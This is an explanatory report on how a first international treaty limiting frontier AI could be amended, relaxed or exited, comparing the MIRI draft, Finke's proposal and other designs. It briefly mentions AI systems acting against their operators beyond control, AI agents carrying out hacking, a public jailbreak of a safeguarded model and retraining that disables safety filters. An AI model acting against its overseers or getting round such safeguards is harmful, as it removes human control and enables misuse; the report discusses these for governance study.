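# How a first international agreement on advanced AI could lead to lasting regulation

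## Why a first agreement on advanced AI would have to change after it is signed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are large models that write software, work on scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers train them by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months, and the computation this takes is called compute. Which systems count as frontier AI changes as the technology improves, so a system at the frontier when governments signed an agreement might be ordinary by the time they first met to review it.

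An agreement on frontier AI would address three main dangers. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop it, with human extinction as the worst case. Early signs of this include several high-profile hacking incidents carried out by AI agents in 2026 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Catastrophic misuse means that people use a capable system to do great harm, for example to engineer a pandemic. Military instability could arise because a state that expects a rival's AI to weaken its ability to retaliate has a reason to escalate early. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists all three, adds unemployment, and notes that governments may weigh them differently. A government worried mostly about pandemics and one worried mostly about a rival's weapons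 could then disagree about whether a limit had worked.

As of early December 2026, no binding global regime for frontier AI exists. The United States and China have opened talks and the United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, but neither requires any state to limit anything. In mid-2026, Finke described efforts towards an international agreement as "still in very early stages". He also wrote that proposals had mostly dealt with the restrictions themselves and had paid little attention to how parties would later weaken or end them.

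### The parts of a treaty that matter for change

The core of a treaty is the set of duties that say what the parties must or must not do. An AI treaty might, for example, forbid training runs above a certain amount of computation. Negotiators often put numbers, lists and measuring methods in technical annexes instead of the main text, because these details go out of date faster than the duties themselves and the treaty can allow a quicker procedure for updating the annexes.

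To run that procedure, many treaties set up a governing body, usually a regular conference of all the parties, which makes the political decisions. A technical body of scientists or inspectors may advise it or check compliance.

The amendment clause sets who may propose a change, how many parties must agree, and whether the change binds those who voted against it. An ordinary amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it, which means formally accepting it after any approval their constitutions require. Some treaties have faster procedures. An adjustment changes an existing limit for all parties by vote, without new ratification. Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. A review clause schedules a conference where the parties assess the treaty and decide on changes.

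Two further clauses set how long a treaty lasts and how a single state can leave it. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a 15-year term with the option of a five-year extension, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no end date. Withdrawal usually requires a notice period: three months in the Biological Weapons Convention, six in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and twelve in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Arms control treaties often also require the departing state to cite "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk.

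### What the law supplies by default

Where a treaty lacks such clauses, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 treaty that sets general rules for treaties, applies. Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, anyone proposing to amend a treaty with many parties must notify all of them, and each has the right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. The amendment does not bind a party that declines it.

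Suppose that states A, B and C have agreed on a cap on training compute, and that A and B later accept a lower cap while C refuses. A and B are then bound by the lower cap towards each other, but the old cap still applies between each of them and C. If D joins afterwards without stating a preference, it is bound by the lower cap towards A and B and by the old one towards C. This arrangement may be tolerable for something like extradition, where duties run between pairs of states. It works badly for AI training, because a state that limits its training runs for one country limits them for all. A and B would have to keep to the lower cap while C could still train up to the old one.

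Article 41 lets two or more parties change the treaty among themselves if the treaty provides for it. They may also do so if the treaty does not prohibit it, as long as the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties or undercut the treaty's purpose. Two leading AI states could probably use this to accept stricter checks on each other, but they could hardly use it to loosen a shared limit that everyone else relies on.

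Under Article 54, parties may end a treaty or withdraw from it as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no clause on ending or leaving, Article 56 says a state may not leave unless the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state leaving under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

A state would probably struggle to use Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, to leave an AI treaty that the technology had outpaced, because the article's conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties that remain. Finke suggests that the article might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.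 That could well satisfy the conditions on consent and transformed duties, but the condition on foresight looks hard to meet because Finke describes the scenario in advance and builds a withdrawal clause around it. Rapid AI progress in general would also be hard to present as unforeseen, since everyone negotiating expects it. Even a state with a good case must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. An objection then leads to dispute settlement.

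Negotiators can avoid much of this. Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so the parties can write a faster amendment rule, and Article 54 lets them leave on whatever terms they agree. But they have to do this at the start, because adding a faster rule later would require an amendment under the slow one.

### Three routes to a mature regime

A mature regime is a lasting set of rules with its own institutions, routine checks and an accepted way to change the rules. Proposals for creating one differ in what they put first.

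Some favor limiting AI development immediately and relaxing the limits later. Finke assumes such an agreement, with an upper bound on the compute used in training. The parties would raise the bound in steps, each time a relaxation condition was met, such as enough progress in safety research. AI would still improve under the bound, since developers would keep finding better data and algorithms. This route most needs a workable way to loosen the limit, because under the default law a single party that preferred the limit could refuse its consent to ending it, and the others would remain bound.

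Other proposals start with shared standards, definitions and institutions, and add duties later. They usually take the legal form of a framework convention, which sets aims and institutions and leaves specific duties to later treaties called protocols. Such an agreement is hard to tighten because each state can decline each new duty, and the states with the most advanced AI industries have the most reason to decline. Finke points out that the 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no binding limits on emissions. He doubts that AI allows time to add limits later, because ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear and AI development is neither. He would therefore have restrictions in force from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

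The remaining route is to start with a few members and add more later. A small group can agree sooner, but a treaty does not bind states that have not consented to it (Article 34 of the Vienna Convention), so outsiders may keep building advanced AI while the members hold back. States that join later may also ask for terms that the founders never considered. Finke assumes that the NATO members and China sign first and then press others to join.

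These routes can overlap, and Finke's own recommendation draws on all of them. Under it, a limited group of states would accept a compute limit immediately, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for raising the limit.

### How much can change between reviews

Five years is a long time in this field. The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the task and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains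 that this measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long it can work unattended.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the estimate using more tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A doubling time of four months falls within that range and makes the arithmetic easy. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. At four months per doubling, it grows 8-fold in a year and about 33,000-fold in five years.

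| Doubling time | Growth between annual reviews | Growth over a five-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 3.6-fold | about 640-fold |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 6.9-fold | about 16,000-fold |
| 4 months (round figure) | 8-fold | about 33,000-fold |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 17-fold | about 1.5 million-fold |

If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every four months, and models can manage one-hour tasks when a treaty enters into force, they would manage tasks that take a full working day by the first annual review. After five years they would manage tasks of about 33,000 hours, or about sixteen years of full-time work for one person. Task length would double three times during the twelve months' notice in Article 56, and once during the four months' notice that Finke recommends, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far.

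The sum illustrates a mismatch between two speeds and is not a forecast of what AI will do in five years. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite, and every figure in the five-year column would put a one-hour model far above that. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks, and also more open-ended ones, on which models did worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

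The doubling time of METR's AI time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human task times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore a better guide to how often a treaty's parties should meet than the horizon is to where they should set a threshold. Doublings are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are ten-fold increases.

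A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on real work inside AI companies to estimate that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measure are more than thirty times as long. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. These findings are a good reason to distrust the large numbers in the table, but a weaker reason to think that a treaty could go unchanged. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, less than one annual review cycle. These are a company's measurements of its own products, but the sceptical case also relies partly on them.

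The pace of AI progress may change while a treaty is in force. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI's help with research. Naam cites two economists who think higher spending explains much of it. Either way, a review schedule that suits the pace of progress in 2026 may not suit the pace in 2029.

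### Rules that lag and rules that bind nobody

Rules can become too loose or too strict as the technology changes. As better algorithms get more out of the same computation, a model built within a compute limit may acquire an ability the negotiators meant to prevent. If safety research removes the danger but the limit stays, the parties give up large benefits for nothing and start looking for a way to leave the agreement. They cannot correct either problem quickly if every government must ratify each change.

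An agreement can also be too easy to change. If a bare majority can lift the limit at any meeting, or a state can leave at short notice for reasons that it alone judges, the agreement restrains governments only as long as it suits them. Developers would also prepare for the limit to end. Finke warns that companies confident that an agreement will expire would spend its last months preparing to scale up, and that companies with money at stake would try to meet any condition for relaxing the limit, regardless of what the condition was meant to ensure. Forbidding withdrawal is not an obvious remedy, because governments' views of AI are likely to shift faster than their views on other subjects, and a state without a lawful way out is more likely to cheat. But the parties can make some parts of a treaty easier to change than others. For example, they could let a technical body update a testing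 method within weeks and still require a large majority to lift the limit that the test is used to enforce.

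## Draft agreements that begin by limiting AI development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of a limits-first agreement, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence until the world can develop it safely, which they think could take decades. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join them.

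### What the MIRI draft limits

The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations computers perform during the run. Article IV bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. A state must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, including its code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. Smaller runs need no approval. Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP, because developers have already released many of these models and nobody can recall them.

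The main cap is below what developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier at the time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low number partly because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

Under a low cap, models could also become more capable through better algorithms. According to an estimate cited in the paper, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen three-fold each year. If that continued, after five years a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow models as capable as those that needed 243 times as much computation at the start. To hold ability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by then, which is below the level where monitoring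 begins. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about seven-fold on its own.

For this reason Article VIII restricts research too. It covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted. Officials would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit, and they could revise those decisions as the field changed. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. If these restrictions worked, algorithms would improve more slowly and the cap would need revising less often. However, they may be the hardest part of the draft to enforce. In a talk on an earlier version, *What Would it Take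 to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

The limits on training depend on knowing where the chips are. Under Article V, each state must move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Article VI extends the tracking to chip factories.

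The paper describes its numbers as guesses, and some have already changed. In August 2025 Scher described a limit of eight chips per unmonitored cluster and a central agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. By November the limit was 16 chips, and most of the power had shifted to the United States and China. The 120-day deadline probably needs revising as well. An appendix on locating chips estimates that finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips will take up to two years, so even a state acting in good faith could miss the deadline.

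### Who may change the limits

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and keep the technical rules up to date. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for four years and could recall him or her. Article XIII lets the Technical Body test models trained within the limits, so it could learn how capable a model a given amount of computation now produces and notice when the cap has become too loose.

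| Kind of change | Who can make it | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a training threshold, cluster size or research boundary | The Director-General, immediately | It lapses after 30 days |
| Ordinary change to a threshold or definition | The Technical Body, subject to a veto by either Council member | The old rule stays |
| Amendment to the articles | The Council, by consensus | The old text stays |

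Suppose a new training method made runs of 10^23 FLOP dangerous. The Director-General could lower the cap the same day, far faster than any procedure that requires ratification, but the lower cap would lapse after thirty days unless both Council members approved it. Scher and colleagues present this consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The rule makes it just as hard to tighten them for more than thirty days, and a government whose companies had just found the new method would have a reason to withhold approval.

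The draft is unclear about whether a Council member's silence counts as consent to a changed definition. Article XIV lets the Technical Body change definitions subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands unless a Council member objects. The commentary on the same article, however, describes such changes as requiring consensus. If one government is slow to respond, the change would stand under the first reading but not the second, so negotiators would have to choose between them.

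Other states have no vote. They can recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years, which assesses the agreement but cannot change it. An amendment takes effect for everybody once the United States and China agree. This avoids a problem with the default law of treaties, under which a lower cap would bind only the states that accepted it. But countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies supply essential equipment and memory for AI chips, would have to accept in advance whatever the two powers later decided. States in that position would probably ask for a Council seat. The draft leaves membership open to negotiation, but every additional seat would add another veto and make the limits harder to revise.

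### Leaving the agreement and lifting the limits

Under Article XV the agreement has no end date. A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During the notice period it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If the state then pursues superintelligence, Article XII allows other parties to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes.

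A small state that left would lose most of its AI industry, but it is hard to see how anyone could hold the United States or China to the same terms. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea, which left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each power shut down the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft. The draft also has no rule for what happens to the Council if one of its two members leaves.

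None of the fifteen articles sets a condition for lifting the limits. The accompanying paper suggests several, but leaves the details open: years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems' aims match those of people; a consensus among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence; strong controls on misuse and proliferation; and a single development project under global monitoring. Governments might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. In the meantime, Article IV lets the Technical Body authorise individual runs above the cap for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology, again subject to a veto.

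Some critics argue that the draft has no exit plan. They would prefer development to continue in controlled steps, each depending on a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). They doubt that governments would sustain a halt for decades, and one critic reports that such regimes often broke down in war games. They also expect more capable AI to speed up safety research, which the draft's restrictions would slow. Defenders reply that the draft's governing body could lift the limits once developers produced credible safety cases. They argue that people who had seen that evidence would judge it better than negotiators could today.

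The defenders are right that the Council could raise the cap by consensus at any time, without a new treaty. But nobody is assigned to decide what a credible safety case would contain, and the Council has no deadline for considering the question. The critics would accept proof that developers can keep a system under control even if they do not trust its aims, whereas Scher and colleagues want a long record of solving alignment problems. If the United States and China disagreed in the same way, they could vote opposite ways on the same safety case.

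### Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit

Finke tries to fill this gap. He examined earlier treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found none that names specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. He therefore proposes four criteria for judging a relaxation condition:

- **Accuracy:** the condition reflects whether the dangers have really been dealt with, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
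- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell when the condition has been met, from evidence that all parties trust.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- **Precedent:** earlier agreements have used a similar condition successfully.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He bases this ranking on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect large economic gains from AI. He then grades seven types of condition.

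| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Right to withdraw after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
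| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deferring the conditions until later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are one author's qualitative judgements, and his text contradicts the table once, where he rates the precedent for having no condition as low. His reasons are more useful than the grades. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but is unrelated to whether AI has become safe. If the condition is a count of incidents, someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause incidents deliberately. The count also measures harm from systems that are already allowed, which is weak evidence about larger ones. If the condition is a global project, any state whose membership is required could keep the limits in force by staying out.

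Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy. Preparedness covers technical safety research and society's ability to withstand cyberattacks and economic upheaval. One option is to ask a council of experts whether lifting the limits would raise the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years. Governments might not accept the answer, since the council could be more or less cautious than they are, or could weigh unemployment against extinction differently. A narrower option is to have the council judge a list of research problems, such as proving mathematically that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs. Many developers think such proofs are out of reach.

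Finke also considers conditions based on tests that developers already run, but his example shows that these could be misleading. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. The developer then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the treaty had made passing the original test the condition for raising the limit, the parties might have raised it just before the safeguard failed. A test of this kind would at least need to stay open to new attackers after the system had passed.

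### What would happen in year five

Finke leaves the choice of preparedness conditions to the parties. He recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society, for the parties to approve. If the parties could not agree on conditions by the end of year five, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any state could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

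This design reverses the order of the 1985 ozone convention, whose parties committed to research before they set limits. A period under the limits would show how they affected safety research, which should help the organisation write better conditions for lifting them. But Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion, and the table cannot support deferring the conditions on that basis. He gives deferred conditions no grade for accuracy because it depends entirely on what the organisation later proposes.

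The design is weakest if the parties reach no agreement. Even an extension requires agreement, so without one the treaty would presumably lapse on its end date if the parties had not accepted the conditions. A government that wanted to end the limits would only have to reject every proposal, so governments that wanted to keep them would have to offer concessions, and their bargaining position would weaken as the date approached. After a two-year extension, the parties would face the same problem in year seven, for which Finke gives no further rule.

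Early expiry would benefit whoever could scale up fastest, probably the states and companies with the most chips and electricity. States that were behind would benefit from a later expiry, because they could improve their algorithms and chip production while the leaders could not use their extra chips for larger training runs. Companies that already had strong models could also prefer a later expiry, since no competitor could train a much larger one in the meantime. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. If that lead survived the five years, American companies would gain the most from letting the agreement lapse, but if it disappeared, the United States might regret having signed and China might be the one that wanted the agreement to end.

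In the MIRI draft, by contrast, the cap stays until both powers agree to change it, so either can keep it in place by refusing. Which default is better depends on the harm each mistake could do. An outdated cap withholds benefits and gives states a reason to cheat or leave, while letting the cap lapse before the danger has passed could be impossible to reverse. For anyone who takes the risk of extinction as seriously as MIRI does, the MIRI default is safer, but it works only if both powers stay in the agreement.

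Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of the parties might be enough. This would stop one minor state from blocking everyone else, but it would do little to restrain a major power that lost the vote. He assumes that the parties cannot shut down each other's chips and that damage to a state's reputation is the main penalty for breaking the agreement. An outvoted power could also leave the agreement in four months by claiming extraordinary events.

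The limit might also have lost much of its effect by year five, because Finke's agreement caps compute but doesn't restrict research on better algorithms. Some governments might reasonably want a lower cap, but the recommendation provides only for raising it.

### States outside the agreement

Even a well-designed exit would matter little if a state outside the agreement built superintelligence first. Critics of a halt argue that cautious countries would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead, so governments would refuse to sign. Scher and colleagues, who share part of this concern, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

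MIRI replies that a coalition could be enough if it controlled the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could cut outsiders off from new chips, and the chips outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete. States that joined would get access to supervised computing, while those that refused would face trade restrictions and possibly sabotage of prohibited projects. MIRI accepts that a pause that isn't global cannot remove all the risk, and that countries with very large numbers of chips would have to join. Outsiders could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage by developing better algorithms, although MIRI expects this to take many years.

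Experience with existing controls is less encouraging. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. By their figures, 10,000 of these chips could complete a training run at the draft's cap in little more than a day. At that rate, a run a hundred times larger would take about four months. If China joined, smugglers would lose a major destination for chips, but the coalition would still need much tighter controls than exist now.

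Finke plans for the possibility that containment fails. His four-month notice period lets members leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that is catching up, and he would drop the withdrawal clause if no such outsider existed. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice and takes away the chips that a departing state would need for a race. Which approach a government prefers depends on what it thinks it would gain by winning. Scher argued in his talk that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy its builder along with everyone else, so it would give nobody a strategic advantage. A government that believed this would help to stop the outsider, but one that expected a military advantage would want Finke's clause. Using that clause could end the agreement when the danger was greatest.

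### Technical change and political will

Scher and colleagues claim that their draft would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective, a caveat they repeated in a conference version published in July 2026. The draft restricts the training of new models but lets people keep using existing ones, because in August 2025 these did not seem capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence. That assumption already looks doubtful. If METR is right that AI's help with research explains most of the recent acceleration, a halt on large training runs would leave capable research assistants in use. The parties would then have to monitor what people used the models for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive and perhaps, in time, impossible.

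The paper also states that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The United States would give up its lead, all members would forgo some benefits of more capable AI, and inspections could expose sensitive information. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) responds that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the draft in a single step. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path that starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before large training runs. After that they would negotiate the limits and test ways to check compliance.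 The full agreement is the fourth of six stages, so on this path the first agreement would not limit training.

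## Proposals that begin with shared standards or a few members

MIRI accepts that governments are not yet willing to cap AI training. Several other groups have designed first agreements that would require less of governments. Some propose a treaty with loose duties that almost every state would sign, while others would begin with common safety tests or with the few countries that produce advanced AI chips. All of these proposals postpone the hardest decisions, so their chances of leading to a mature regime depend on what would make governments return to those decisions.

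| Proposal | Agreed first | Left for later | Who decides the next step | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Aims, institutions and a few firm duties | Detailed duties, in protocols | The conference of the parties, then each state that ratifies | A list of protocols, perhaps with deadlines |
| Conditional treaty | Audits above a compute threshold and a duty to pause dangerous models | The threshold itself and the tests | National AI safety institutes | A training run that crosses the threshold, or a bad test result |
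| Four institutions | National rules on notification and testing | Inspections, chip restrictions and a joint project | National regulators, then the United States and its allies | Growing risk, or the success of an earlier phase |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Common standards and a body to certify states | Stricter standards | The certifying body | A state's failure to meet the standards |

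### A framework convention with some firm duties

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a 2024 chapter by Villalobos and Maas on a framework convention for AI, makes the fullest legal case for starting broadly. They compare such a convention with the piecemeal approach, in which states write a separate treaty for each problem as they understand it at the time and set up no procedure for later agreements.

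Separate treaties would probably follow existing political divisions. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead. China might then lead a group of developing countries towards a rival treaty that emphasised sharing AI's benefits and strictly controlling its risks. A framework convention could bring both groups into one treaty by stating the duties on safety and benefit-sharing loosely at first. It would also guarantee every member a place in later negotiations.

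Villalobos and Maas also argue that governments know too little about AI to write detailed rules for it now. Negotiators writing a treaty under pressure could fix a poor rule in place for decades. Under a framework convention, they could wait for better evidence before putting the details in a protocol.

However, the wait for protocols could be long. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force eleven and twenty-two years after the climate convention did, and the two main protocols on biological diversity took ten and twenty-one years. The ozone treaties followed one another much faster. Some states may also treat the convention's vague duties as all they have to do, or ratify it and then refuse every protocol that would make those duties specific.

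Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid convention that would cover AI broadly but include detailed duties wherever states already agree. An international body would start checking compliance with those duties immediately, and the conference of the parties could develop the checks further without a protocol. The convention would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, and it could make access to markets or to AI's benefits depend on compliance. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a precedent for combining firm and open duties, since it set detailed rules for transporting waste and left liability to a later protocol.

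The hybrid only works if states already agree on some firm duties, and there is little evidence that they do. Villalobos and Maas point to United Nations resolutions that support "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but the bans they suggest are far more specific. One would cover highly advanced systems that can plan over longer periods. Companies already sell AI with some of this ability, so negotiators would have to decide whether the ban applied to existing products. The list of protocols also has limits, because a duty to negotiate does not oblige states to agree.

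### A treaty whose duties depend on the model

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals before presenting its own. The earlier ones would start regulating models at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range. Some add higher tiers. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, for example, would reserve riskier models for an international laboratory and ban the riskiest until adequate controls exist.

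Scholefield and colleagues' own treaty would let AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, choose a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it. A developer would face no audits for a model below the threshold, but for one above it would have to convince the institutes that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk.

Suppose the institutes choose 10^25 FLOP, and a company plans a model that will need 4 × 10^25. The company rents chips from a cloud provider, which checks the company's identity and reports how much computation the company uses. Accredited private auditors examine whether thieves could steal the model and whether the company has sound procedures for managing risk. Once training starts, the national institute tests the model at intervals it has approved, such as every 10^25 FLOP. Its testers can examine the model's internal workings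 as well as its answers.

The testers find nothing alarming in the first two tests. At 3 × 10^25 FLOP, they find that the model can guide a non-expert through much of the work of making a dangerous virus. The institute asks for a safety case, and the company replies that its filters will block such requests. The testers then retrain a copy of the model, and the filters stop working. The institute concludes that the risk is unacceptable, and the government must make the company pause. The company could presumably return with better safeguards, but the proposal does not specify what evidence would end the pause or who would hear an appeal.

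This procedure avoids some of the difficulties of changing a fixed cap. The institutes could revise the threshold without needing governments to ratify the change. The parties also would not need to agree on a single condition for relaxing the treaty as a whole, because each model that satisfied the institutes could go ahead.

The disadvantage is that the proposal relies heavily on tests that are not yet good enough. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to make evaluations comprehensive, and the British institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Under the same treaty, a strict institute might therefore pause every model above the threshold, while a lenient one in another country might approve any model in which it found nothing wrong.

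National loyalties would make this worse. For security reasons, an institute may only be able to run the most thorough tests on models from its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. In practice, American and Chinese institutes would each judge their own country's models, even though the treaty needs both countries as members. Each government would be relying on its rival to stop a model that the rival might badly want. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but they would still have the institutes decide when to pause and the states enforce that decision.

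They also recognise that governments may not sign a treaty until AI has caused visible harm. In the meantime, they recommend security audits, customer checks by cloud providers and a system for reporting incidents. These measures would be useful without a treaty and could build support for one.

### From national rules to an agreement on chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a more gradual route through four institutions. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the NPT is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

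One proposal begins with national regulation. A developer would first notify its government of a planned frontier training run. Later the developer would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval before starting. A duty to share safety test results could also become a requirement to get permission before releasing the model, and reports on the use of data centres could lead to inspections. Governments would tighten these duties as AI became more capable, so they would not have to accept the strictest version at the start.

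An International AI Agency would then make the national rules consistent. National institutes would test the same generation of models, compare their results and agree on the best methods, which governments would adopt as standards at international summits. The agency would check compliance, at first by comparing companies' published promises with their actions and by monitoring chips remotely, and finally by inspecting data centres. Like the nuclear agency, it would also help members share the technology's benefits, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

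The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would help enforce the agency's standards. Chip companies would record the owner of each advanced chip in a register, and Belfield thinks reports from only six companies could be enough to start it. Random audits would follow. Manufacturers could later add features to the chips, such as a way to check a chip's location by timing its response to a signal. In the final phase, members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant, and stockpiling chips would not protect a state from this restriction for long.

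Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier AI together. They would begin with a pilot training run. With each new generation of chips, roughly every one or two years, they would decide whether to pay for a larger computing cluster. If the project went well, they could sell it the best chips first and merge the remaining private projects into it. Belfield expects the United States to make the main decisions. Allies could object or leave but would probably have no vote.

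Each step is small enough to be worth taking even if the next one never happens, which makes the plan easier to start but easier to abandon. Belfield expects the early institutions to create pressure for stricter ones, because a country that regulates its own companies will not want their foreign competitors to go unregulated. That is plausible, but the government could instead weaken its own rules, since nothing in the plan commits it to continue.

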